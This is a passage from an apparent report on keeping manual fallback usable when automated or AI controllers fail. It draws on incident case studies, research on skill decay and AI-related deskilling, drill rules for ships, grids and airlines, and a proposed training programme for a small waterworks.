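The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It named the backup manual mode as a contributing factor because that mode allowed the accidental transfer. According to the Navy, several of the sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with a considerably different steering system and hadn't learned this one properly.

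The pump's hand position bypasses the switch that keeps the pump from running dry, and the ships' backup mode also removed a safeguard against mistakes. A crew that routinely uses such a mode works without the safeguard every day, even though it needs the mode only when the computers fail. The NTSB therefore recommended that the Navy keep these ships in the computer-assisted mode except in an emergency.

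One drawback of that advice is that sailors who use the backup only in emergencies won't be familiar with it, so the Navy would have to drill them on it. A clear indication of which station has control would help in either mode. The steering was adequate, but for three minutes nobody on the bridge knew that the sailor in the next seat had control of it.

### The Progress collision with Mir, 1997

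The crew of the Russian space station Mir knew who had control but couldn't see well enough to use it. On 25 June 1997, the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, guided an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards a docking by hand. An automatic system called Kurs normally did this, using radio signals to measure the ship's distance and speed relative to the station. Russia bought Kurs from Ukraine at growing expense and wanted to know whether crews could dock ships without it. Tsibliyev was therefore testing the fallback, not responding to a failure of the automation, and the test used a real spacecraft and put a crew of three at risk.

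Tsibliyev steered the approaching Progress from inside Mir, using two hand controllers and a television screen. The screen showed the view from a camera on the Progress, so he saw Mir from outside, often against bright clouds. Ground controllers had switched off the Kurs radar, apparently because they suspected it had interfered with the picture during a failed attempt in March. This left him without its measurements of distance and speed.

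He had to judge both from the size of the station on the screen, which is hard from far away. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the image of an object a kilometre away grows by only 0.3% each second. At 100 metres, it grows by 3% a second, which is much easier to notice, but only 33 seconds remain before contact. An approach that is too fast therefore looks almost the same as a safe one until there is little time to brake.

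His two crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the cargo ship through the windows, with a handheld rangefinder to measure its distance, but couldn't find it until it was very close. Tsibliyev fired the braking thrusters, but the Progress struck a solar panel and then the hull of the Spektr module, and air began to escape. The crew cut the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed off the module. They survived, but the station lost much of its electricity.

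Tsibliyev also hadn't practised enough. He had left Earth on 10 February, so he hadn't used a ground simulator for at least four and a half months. Since launch he had tried to dock a Progress by remote control only once, in March, when the television picture failed and the cargo ship missed the station by about 200 metres. Stephen Ellis, a NASA researcher, argued in *Collision in Space* (2000) that it was risky to require crews to perform difficult tasks when their training was out of date. He also recorded that NASA had identified stress, fatigue and lack of sleep as contributing factors.

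Nobody can say how much recent practice would have helped. Research on the loss of unused skills makes it plausible that Tsibliyev had become worse at the task, but a pilot who had just practiced would also have had no distance reading on the screen. The missing information looks like the larger problem. After the March attempt, the controllers had good reason to doubt the picture on the screen, yet they changed the procedure in a way that made the crew depend on it more.

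Later the same day, a cruder fallback worked. The damaged station had begun to spin, and its remaining panels no longer faced the Sun. Foale estimated how fast it was spinning by holding his thumb up to the window and watching the stars pass behind it, and the crew used the engines of their docked Soyuz capsule to turn the station. They had hours to do this, and they could see directly whether each attempt had worked.

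### Driverless taxis in San Francisco, 2025

There doesn't yet seem to be a detailed first-hand account of people taking over industrial machinery from a failing AI controller. The nearest recent case involves the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may ask remote staff to confirm its judgement before it crosses. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time, and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the street for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in batches.

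The remote staff answer questions but don't steer, so this was a weaker form of control than a takeover, and the AI hadn't broken down. Still, a team that can easily help one car at a time may be far too small when a common cause, such as a power cut, leaves hundreds needing help at once. The Ukrainian distributors had the same problem with over 50 substations, but stopped cars can also block ambulances, which substations without power don't.

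### The cases side by side

| Case | Control lost | Manual path | Time | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote operation of breakers at over 50 substations | Crews closed breakers on site | 3–6 hours to restore power; months of manual working | Power restored | Working breakers, crews used to manual work, and a process that could wait |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | IT systems in most business areas | Paper procedures and more hand operation | Over two weeks of extra manual work | Four of five business areas near normal in a week; one unit almost stopped | Probably how far each plant depended on order data |
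| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Automatic trim acted on a false sensor reading | Hand wheel connected by cables | Under 4 minutes | Crash, 157 deaths | Air loads at high speed, with the stabiliser far out of position |
| John S. McCain, 2017 | None; the crew moved steering to another console by mistake | Backup mode on the bridge, and steering at the stern | About 3 minutes | Collision, 10 deaths | Nobody knew which station had control |
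| Progress and Mir, 1997 | None; controllers left the automatic docking system off for a trial | Hand controllers and a television picture | Minutes in the final approach | Collision, crew survived | No distance or speed readings, and old training |
| Waymo, 2025 | None; cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights | Remote staff answered requests | Several hours | Congestion; fleet withdrawn | Too many requests at once |

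The fallbacks worked best when people had hours to act and the process didn't get worse quickly. The three collisions and crashes happened within minutes, but lack of time alone doesn't explain them, because three minutes would have been enough on the destroyer if somebody had noticed which console was active.

Two of the five older cases were successes, but this 40% is not a meaningful success rate for manual fallbacks. Fatal accidents get thorough public investigations, while an operator who turns a knob and keeps the water running may leave only a line in a logbook. The successful Lion Air flight is well known only because the aircraft crashed the next day. In SANS's account of Ukraine, the writer mentions having seen many control systems fail for a time without any power cut, and hardly anyone has heard of those failures. Computing a success rate would require a record of every occasion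 on which people had to take over, including the uneventful ones.

Even with such a record, the researcher would have to decide what counts as a success. The Ukrainian crews restored the power quickly, but 225,000 customers had already lost it. On Mir and the John S. McCain, the automatic system hadn't failed, so neither case shows how well people respond to a failure. The incidents are more useful as a list of things to check at a particular plant. Staff at the town's pumping station could check whether the knob still works no matter what the controller has done, whether everyone can tell who has control, and whether they can read the tank level with every screen switched off.

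## How quickly do operators lose the ability to run things by hand?

Staff at the pumping station can show in an afternoon that the manual control knob works, but it is harder to show that the operators could run the station by hand for a week after an AI controller has run it for five years. The classic reasons to doubt that they could are more than forty years old and come from conventional automation.

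### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about computer control of industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. She was a psychologist at University College London. Her argument has six steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of the rest.
2. The operator's remaining jobs are to watch the automation and to take over when it goes wrong.
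3. Nobody can watch attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.
4. Skills and knowledge fade without use, and watching gives little practice.
5. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.
6. Automation that rarely fails therefore leaves its operators with the least practice, and they may need the most training.

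According to Bainbridge, the physical skill that fades is mainly a sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Suppose an operator at the town's waterworks doses chlorine by hand, and the water takes 20 minutes to reach the instrument that measures it. The reading is 0.8 milligrams per litre and should be 1.0. If she is in practice, she raises the dose by 0.2 and waits. If she is out of practice, she raises it by 0.2, sees no change after five minutes and adds another 0.2, then does the same at ten and fifteen minutes. The reading later climbs to 1.6, and she can't easily tell whether she misjudged the dose or the dosing pump is faulty.

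Mental skills also depend on use. People more easily recall knowledge they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they develop knowledge of a process only by applying it and seeing the results. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency lacks that picture, even if she practised last week.

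Bainbridge pointed out that people can't check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Her point applies better to AI than to the controllers of 1983. An operator could work out in her head what two float switches should do, but not what a neural network should forecast for tomorrow's demand.

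The argument has exceptions. Some operators keep practicing, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where they switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Some takeovers are also easy. If the town's server crashes on a quiet morning while the tank is full, the operator has eight hours to turn one knob. A takeover is harder when the controller has been compensating for a growing fault, such as a leak, because the readings can look normal until the fault is too large to control.

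### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. It measured the loss as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the spread of scores. The effect size was close to zero immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap does worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training.

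Skill at physical tasks and those that depend on speed held up better than skill at mental tasks and those that depend on accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, links greater loss to longer disuse, heavier mental demands and "closed-loop" tasks. In this field, a closed-loop task has a definite beginning and end, like a start-up procedure, whereas an open-loop task, like steering, is continuous. Switching a treatment plant to manual is largely closed-loop because it means setting certain valves and breakers in a certain order. Operators may therefore forget how to begin a takeover before they forget how to keep the plant steady afterwards.

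Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) wrote that procedural skill decays significantly within a few weeks for many tasks. They said other researchers had observed this in chemical operators, astronauts and army riflemen.

The figure for gaps of more than a year is probably less certain. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, criticises earlier reviews for covering a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps. An effect size also doesn't give ph, the chance that people fail in a takeover, because an operator who scores far below a fresh trainee may still run the pump well enough, while one who scores slightly below may forget a critical valve.

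### Airline pilots without their automation

People in most of these studies had stopped doing the task altogether. Airline pilots are more like the town's operators, because they watch automation do work they once did themselves.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours. They flew some stretches on autopilot and others by hand, with or without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. They also had to navigate by older radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings and gave the pilots three instrument faults.

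All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments and to navigate by beacons. Only two still sometimes practised flying without the autopilot and flight director, and none practised navigating by beacons.

| Task without automation | How often it went wrong |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival, without autopilot or flight director | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the assigned altitude in the same conditions | 5 of 48 assignments |
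| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after breaking it off | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Check a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 pilots |
| Avoid a stall warning when the airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots missed one of 48 altitude assignments during arrival on autopilot, compared with five by hand, but with so few pilots this difference could be chance. Navigation was clearly worse, and only one pilot completed it without a significant error. The others mostly still knew how to operate the beacon equipment, but they made more serious mistakes when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this is "flat-out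 intellectual work".

Pilots who noticed the instrument faults didn't always deal with them. All 16 remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots sorted out the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the other half had between four and thirteen.

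These results support Bainbridge's claim more for mental skills than for physical ones. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. Casner and colleagues compare this with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped their flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots' skill with the controls lasted well if they had learned it well at first, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position deteriorated significantly.

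About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. On autopilot, their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that careless supervision may have weakened these pilots' skills, but some people may be more easily distracted, with or without automation.

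The study doesn't show how quickly the pilots lost any skill, because nobody had tested them years earlier and it didn't compare them with pilots who flew without automation. The hand-flying result may also depend on practice that plant operators don't get, since 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and followed the flight director by hand.

### Doctors who work with AI

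The best-known study of skill loss among AI users is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, after which the examination date determined whether the AI was used. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards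 (22.4%). This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI during those months, so other changes could also explain the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggested that fatigue or haste could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, and the researchers acknowledge that those centres could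 have had an unusually good first period by chance.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. This is surprising if the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, since earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight points. Different patients or heavier workloads may have lowered detection in all examinations, or the doctors may have searched less carefully both with and without AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

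Lack of practice can't easily explain the fall, even if AI caused it. The doctors still did the full task regularly, because nearly half the examinations in the second period were done without AI. A change of habit seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The difference matters for manual fallback, because a person may correct a bad habit after a reminder but needs training to recover a lost skill.

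Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, skill reallocation, in a letter published under the same title as the study. When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as checking that they see the whole bowel wall. In their view, this is harmful only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions.

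#### Later studies

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

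This is better evidence than the Polish comparison, because the researchers planned it in advance and measured each doctor's performance again after removing the AI. But it can't rule out a smaller loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five points. It also had no group that worked without AI throughout.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a single Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. In an analysis of 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over time.

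But the detection rate may not capture what matters most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, a steady detection rate could hide a decline in thoroughness. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, even though the overall detection rate fell.

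These studies don't establish that working with AI for a few months makes experienced doctors worse without it. *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of such a loss in medicine.

### How much of this applies to control rooms

The Norwegian and Japanese results shouldn't reassure the town's utility much. A doctor who uses a polyp detector still moves the camera and looks at every image, but the town's operator doesn't touch the pump while the controller runs it, so she might go years without practice. She also has to switch from watching a screen to running equipment when she takes over, while the doctor's task is the same with the tool on or off.

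The pilots' situation is closer to an operator's, and the difference between hand skills and thinking probably applies in control rooms too. An operator is more likely to struggle to work out why the pressure is high and the current low, or to keep track of the tank, the burst main and the second station at once, than to forget how to turn a knob. But a pilot has practised flying by hand until it is automatic, while an operator may have run the plant manually only five times. Casner and colleagues warn that their hand-flying result assumes the pilots had mastered the skill to begin with.

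Their percentages don't transfer at all. No published experiment seems to have tested control room operators before and after an AI controller took over their plant, so a utility can't look up how many months of disuse are safe. At the time of Casner's study, aviation rules let a pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but allowed only six months of inactivity for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking. A waterworks could sensibly set different intervals for different tasks too, but it has no comparable evidence for choosing them.

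AI may also change what operators need to know to take over. The town's controller lets the tank run low when electricity is expensive, which operators used to avoid. After a few years of this, they may have to take over at a tank level that even the most experienced of them never had to manage by hand.

### Different kinds of loss

"Skill" covers several things that a plant can lose at different speeds:

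| What the plant loses | Example at the waterworks | How the loss happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skill | Opening a valve slowly enough to avoid a pressure surge | Slowly, if people once learned it well |
| Diagnosis | Telling a shut valve from a lost water supply | Sooner, unless people keep working through faults |
| Memory of procedures | The order of steps for switching treatment to manual | Often within weeks |
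| Local knowledge | Which gauge reads low and which valve sticks | When people stop visiting, or when equipment changes |
| Experienced staff | The last operator who ran the station before the controller | In a day, when that person leaves |

Written instructions can make up for a poor memory of procedures, as they did for the lone operator at Trygar's Town of X-Ray. They help less with diagnosis, because nobody can write a procedure for every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

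Local knowledge can go out of date even if nobody has forgotten anything. An operator may remember that the pump starts at full speed, although a contractor has since fitted a variable-speed drive. None of the skill-loss studies above measured this kind of knowledge, so its importance is a matter of judgement. Retired workers who return in an emergency, as some did at Norsk Hydro, bring back old skills but may not know how the plant has changed.

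A plant can also lose manual skills through staff turnover, even if no individual operator gets worse. Suppose ten operators had run the town's pumps by hand before the AI controller arrived. Each year one in ten operators leaves, and the replacements have only worked with the controller. After ten years, about 35% of the staff have manual experience. If two people chosen at random work the night shift, the chance that neither has ever run the pumps by hand is 42% after ten years and 77% after 20.

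Bainbridge wrote that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This loss of skill can go unnoticed for years, because experienced staff handle the occasional failure and everyone concludes that the fallback works.

### Operators who never learned manual control

Skill decay is the loss of an ability someone once had, so it doesn't describe an operator who joined after the controller took over. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, notes that she assumed people had once done every task by hand, while many systems today were "born automated". A new waterworks designed around AI may have no former manual operators.

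New operators who have never controlled the process by hand need a first course in manual control rather than a refresher. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but someone who has never kept a tank level steady by hand has no experience to recall. The course needs to include time at the equipment or on a simulator. Bainbridge argued that people who are taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand much of it or remember it for long.

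Working alongside good automation may not teach new operators to do the work by hand either. In the Norwegian trial, seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they used AI, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after they stopped. The improvement from the first phase to the last was not significant after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and the reason for the examination. Some doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the result is uncertain. Each had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, whereas a new operator at the town's station may never have turned the knob.

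Operators with and without manual experience can have identical training records. An operator with 20 years of manual work and a colleague hired last spring may both be marked "refresher completed", although the colleague only followed the trainer's instructions for an hour. A supervisor who needs someone to run the station alone tonight can't tell from those records which of them has ever done it.

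## What training and practice keep a manual fallback usable?

A supervisor can rely on a training-record entry such as "refresher completed" only if she knows what the operator had to do for it. Rules for ships, power grids and airlines specify this in varying detail. None covers AI, but a utility that has to create its own exercises can copy much from them and avoid some of their gaps.

### What existing rules require

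SOLAS requires crews to hold an emergency steering drill at least once every three months. During the drill, the crew steers from the steering machinery compartment and practises communicating with the bridge. The text that the Nippon Foundation reproduces also requires the crew to operate any alternative power supply.

Separately from the drill, the crew checks the equipment within 12 hours before departure. According to the Nippon Foundation, this check includes comparing the rudder indicators with the rudder's actual position. A government may let ships on regular short voyages do the check weekly instead, but this waiver doesn't cover the drill.

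US rules require much the same drill for ships entering US waters. Under *Tests before entering or getting underway*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), a crew that doesn't drill every three months must do so within 48 hours before entry. The minimum contents of the drill cover what the crew must operate but not how well. A crew that takes 15 minutes to gain control can still log the drill, although the sailors on the John S. McCain had about three minutes. The SOLAS steering requirements are being revised, but the changes are not expected to take effect until January 2032, according to Lloyd's Register's *SDC 11 Summary Report* (2025).

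Power companies practise switching from their main control centre to a backup. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, requires them to have a plan for bringing the backup fully into use within two hours. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* requires staff to test the plan every year, time the changeover and run the grid from the backup for at least two continuous hours. The main and backup functions must not depend on each other. But the two centres may run similar software, so a company could pass the test every year without anyone closing a breaker by hand.

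Another standard, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, covers recovery from a blackout using blackstart units, which are generators that can start without electricity from the grid. It sets separate training duties for control room operators, field crews and the staff of these generators. The American energy regulator, FERC (2026), lists both standards as current.

The basic American rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days, and eCFR's *Pilot qualification* allows them to use a sufficiently realistic simulator. For captains on smaller commuter and charter flights, eCFR's *Pilot qualifications* adds that the captain must have been "the sole manipulator of the flight controls". Neither requirement covers navigation between takeoff and landing, where the pilots in Casner's experiment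 made their most serious mistakes.

eCFR's *Pilots* comes closer to practising a takeover. It requires every airline pilot to train for unusual situations in an advanced simulator, including flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable. The Flight Safety Foundation describes this as part of both initial and recurrent training.

| Who and for what | Required practice | Interval |
|---|---|---|
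| Ship's crew, steering failure | Steer from the machinery compartment, communicate with the bridge, use alternative power | 3 months |
| Grid operators, loss of control centre | Change over to the backup and run from it for 2 hours | 1 year |
| Grid operators, blackout | Restoration training, with no minimum length | 1 year |
| Field switching crews, blackout tasks outside their normal work | 2 hours of training | 2 calendar years |
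| Staff who start blackstart units | 2 hours of training; the unit itself must pass a start test every 3 calendar years | 2 calendar years |
| Airline pilots, recent experience | Three takeoffs and landings | 90 days |
| Airline pilots, unusual situations | Slow flight, unreliable airspeed, and instrument departure and arrival, all by hand; recovery from upsets, stalls and bounced landings | Initial and recurrent training |

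There doesn't seem to be a comparable public rule that fixes how often the staff of automated trains must drive by hand.

The rules give no experimental basis for their intervals, which seem to have been set by custom. The interval for pilots is 90 days, even though they take off and land as part of their job. Field crews need an average of only one hour of training a year in restarting a dead grid, even though they may never have helped to do it. Evidence on skill decay suggests a shorter interval for the blackout task, because memory of procedures fades within weeks. Cost and ease of scheduling probably explain the difference better than research on memory does.

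### What makes practice last

Several short sessions usually work better than one long one. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (1999), Donovan and Radosevich combined 63 studies and found an average advantage of 0.46 standard deviations for spaced practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who spaced her practice did better than about 68% of those who crammed. The advantage was much smaller for complex tasks, so a utility shouldn't expect the full benefit when training people to diagnose faults.

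The best gap between learning something and reviewing it depends on how long people have to remember it. In the 2008 experiment *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda and colleagues taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts once, and tested them up to a year later. For a test after a year, the best gap was 5–10% of that time, or about three to five weeks. A new operator who learns to take over in January might therefore practice again in February instead of waiting for an annual refresher. A month is only a sensible starting point, though, because the experiment tested memory for obscure facts rather than for procedures such as operating a pump.

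Overlearning is continuing to practise a skill after first getting it right. Driskell, Willis and Copper's 1992 meta-analysis, *Effect of Overlearning on Retention*, found a moderate benefit, a correlation of about 0.3 with later performance. Most of the experiments retested people fairly soon, so this is weak evidence of how much overlearning helps with a skill that has to last a year.

An army experiment is closer to a takeover because it involved a physical procedure. In Schendel and Hagman's 1982 paper, *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over a Prolonged Retention Interval*, reservists took apart and reassembled a machine gun. Some stopped once they had done it correctly, some did extra practice straight away, and others did it as a refresher halfway through an eight-week break. After the break, both groups with extra practice made clearly fewer errors than the group without it. For the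 pump, a few more starts after the first correct one would take only minutes, as long as the operator lets the motor cool between them.

Practice also has to vary. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots a stall, an engine failure and a sudden change of wind in a simulator. When the events occurred as they had in training, the pilots responded quickly and consistently. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses varied widely and were often less appropriate. A monthly exercise at ten on a Tuesday, always with a half-full tank, would mostly prepare the town's operators for those conditions. Unannounced drills vary the timing, but the fault and the starting conditions need to vary too.

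Working the manual controls takes little practice compared with diagnosing what has gone wrong. *Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel* (Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues, 1977) compared ways of teaching diagnosis using a simulated chemical plant. Trainees taught rules for reading the panel did better on faults they had never seen than trainees taught the theory of the plant, but the groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. If a utility's drills repeat the same few faults, its operators will score well, but the utility won't learn whether they can diagnose a new one.

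The combinations of motor current and outlet pressure described earlier are rules of this kind. An operator can practise them without running a pump, using cards that show two gauge readings.

### Live operation, simulators and tabletop exercises

Live manual operation tests the most. The operator has to drive to the station and use the real knob and gauge, and she may discover that the padlock has rusted. It also need not cost much. If the town's pump lifts water 50 metres, it uses about 70 kilowatts. Running it throughout an eight-hour shift without regard to electricity prices, at 10 pence more per kilowatt-hour, adds about £56, which is less than the cost of the operator's time.

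Live exercises can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The Progress spacecraft that hit the Mir space station was on a trial of the manual docking system. In 2001, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported that accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 seafarers in ten years, all during exercises or tests that experienced people were carrying out or supervising. *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary*, from the Liberian ship registry LISCR, describes planned amendments to international rules that would allow more use of simulation devices in testing such equipment, to address the safety constraints of full-scale tests. The amendments are due to enter into force in January 2028 and apply to new installations from January 2031. They cover equipment tests and don't replace crew drills.

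Live practice is safer when a second means of control is ready to use. In the Nautical Institute's *Check your steering gear*, a mariner describes a steering failure during departure that could have been disastrous if tugs had not still been attached to the ship. At the pumping station, the equivalent is a trainer beside the knob, a controller ready to resume and a tank that is well over half full.

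Simulators let operators practise with faults that nobody would create on purpose, such as a burst main or a false level reading, and try several in an hour. A simulator doesn't have to copy every feature of the real system. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness*, a 1992 meta-analysis by Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, combined 26 experiments and found that adding simulator sessions to flights consistently improved jet pilots' training compared with flights alone, while simulating the aircraft's motion by moving the cabin added little. For practising diagnosis at the pumping station, a spreadsheet that updates the tank level, current and pressure would probably be realistic enough.

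But a simulator can also train people incorrectly if it misrepresents the equipment. In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that its 737 MAX simulator software couldn't reproduce some flight conditions and said it had corrected the fault. News reports linked the fault to the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which the crew of flight 302 had been unable to move. The town's spreadsheet would have a similar flaw if it showed the hand circuit working every time.

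In a tabletop exercise, people sit in a room and talk through an emergency. It costs little to run and can reveal that two managers each think the other will decide, or that nobody has arranged for hospitals to get water first. It can't test equipment or what people can physically do. When somebody says "I drive to the station and switch to hand", everyone moves on without discovering that the drive takes 50 minutes in traffic, that the torch battery is flat or that the knob now leads to the programmable logic controller (PLC). The exercise also can't test whether people would notice an emergency, because they already know that one has begun.

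The town's utility would do best to use all of these, with live practice for the basic takeover, simulated readings for diagnosis, and discussion for decisions that involve several departments. A nuclear plant or an airline would have to shift most of the live practice to simulators.

### What operators need besides skill

A practised operator can still fail because a document or a key is missing. NERC requires a copy of the backup plan at both the main and the backup control centre, but the copy can be electronic. After an attack like the one on Norsk Hydro, staff might be unable to open the file, so the pumping station needs its procedure on paper, next to the knob. For ships, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *ANNEX B* (2026), draft guidance on the SOLAS rules, makes the owner responsible for giving the crew simple operating instructions and a block diagram for the steering gear.

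A good procedure for the pump fits on one page and lists the normal current and pressure, the level at which to stop the pump, and the phone number of someone who can close valves in the town. Whoever changes the equipment should have to update the page too. NERC allows 60 days to update the backup plan after any part of it changes, which would be too long for instructions on which switch to turn.

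The operator also needs a way to talk to a colleague at the tank when the utility's network is down. Under NERC's *Standard COM-001-2.1 — Communications* (2017), control centres had to test an alternative channel every month and arrange a repair or a replacement if it failed. Its successor, *COM-001-3 Communications*, still requires an alternative channel. NERC explained that the main and alternative channels must not use the same medium (FERC, 2015). Under that rule, a handheld radio would count as a backup for a mobile phone, but a second phone on the same network would not.

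Long takeovers depend on having enough people. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each. Keeping one person at the pump and another at the tank takes 8.4 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A staff of ten could manage that for a week or two, but not for the two months or more that the Ukrainian companies had to work by hand. The utility could reduce the number of people needed by putting a second level display at the station, or by letting float switches run the pump once the operator has found out what went wrong.

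### Returning to automatic control

Turning the controller back on is a separate task, and the people doing it may have been awake all night. NERC's restoration standard requires a process for handing operations back to the organisation that normally balances electricity supply and demand, and operators' annual training must cover that handover.

At the pumping station, turning the knob from hand to auto moves it through the off position, so a running pump stops. If the controller is commanding the pump to run, the pump restarts a moment later. This quick restart can damage the motor and send a pressure wave through the pipe. It is safer for the operator to stop the pump normally, leave the knob in the off position while the water settles, and check that the controller's current command is also off before turning the knob to auto.

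Dosing equipment can also have a problem called windup. Many controllers keep adding up the difference between the target and the reading, and increase their output until the difference disappears. They may continue to do this while a person has control. Suppose the chlorine target is 1.0 milligrams per litre and the operator holds it safely at 0.9 for ten hours. If the controller raises its intended dose by 0.05 milligrams per litre every hour, that dose will be 0.5 higher when automatic control resumes. To prevent this, someone has to reset the controller before switching back to it or make sure that it follows the manual setting while it is disconnected.

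A period of manual operation might have less visible effects on a learned controller. If the supplier retrains the controller on data from that period, the controller could learn the operator's emergency decisions as examples of normal pumping. The utility can mark those hours in its records so that the supplier leaves them out of the training data.

After the pump returns to automatic control, someone should stay until the controller has started and stopped it at least once. This could take most of a day because the controller waits for cheap electricity.

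### A one-year programme for the pumping station

The programme below assumes ten operators. No study supports its exact numbers. The quarterly interval comes from the rules for ships and pilots, and the other figures are based on the size of the tank or a judgement about what a small utility can afford.

| When | Exercise | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Contact the supervisor by radio; find the key, torch and paper procedure | Contact within 5 minutes and nothing missing |
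| Every quarter, each operator alone | Start the pump by hand | Water moving within 10 minutes of arrival, checked by current and pressure, with no help |
| Every quarter, each operator | Diagnose two faults from gauge readings, at least one of them new | Correct cause or correct next check for both, within 15 minutes |
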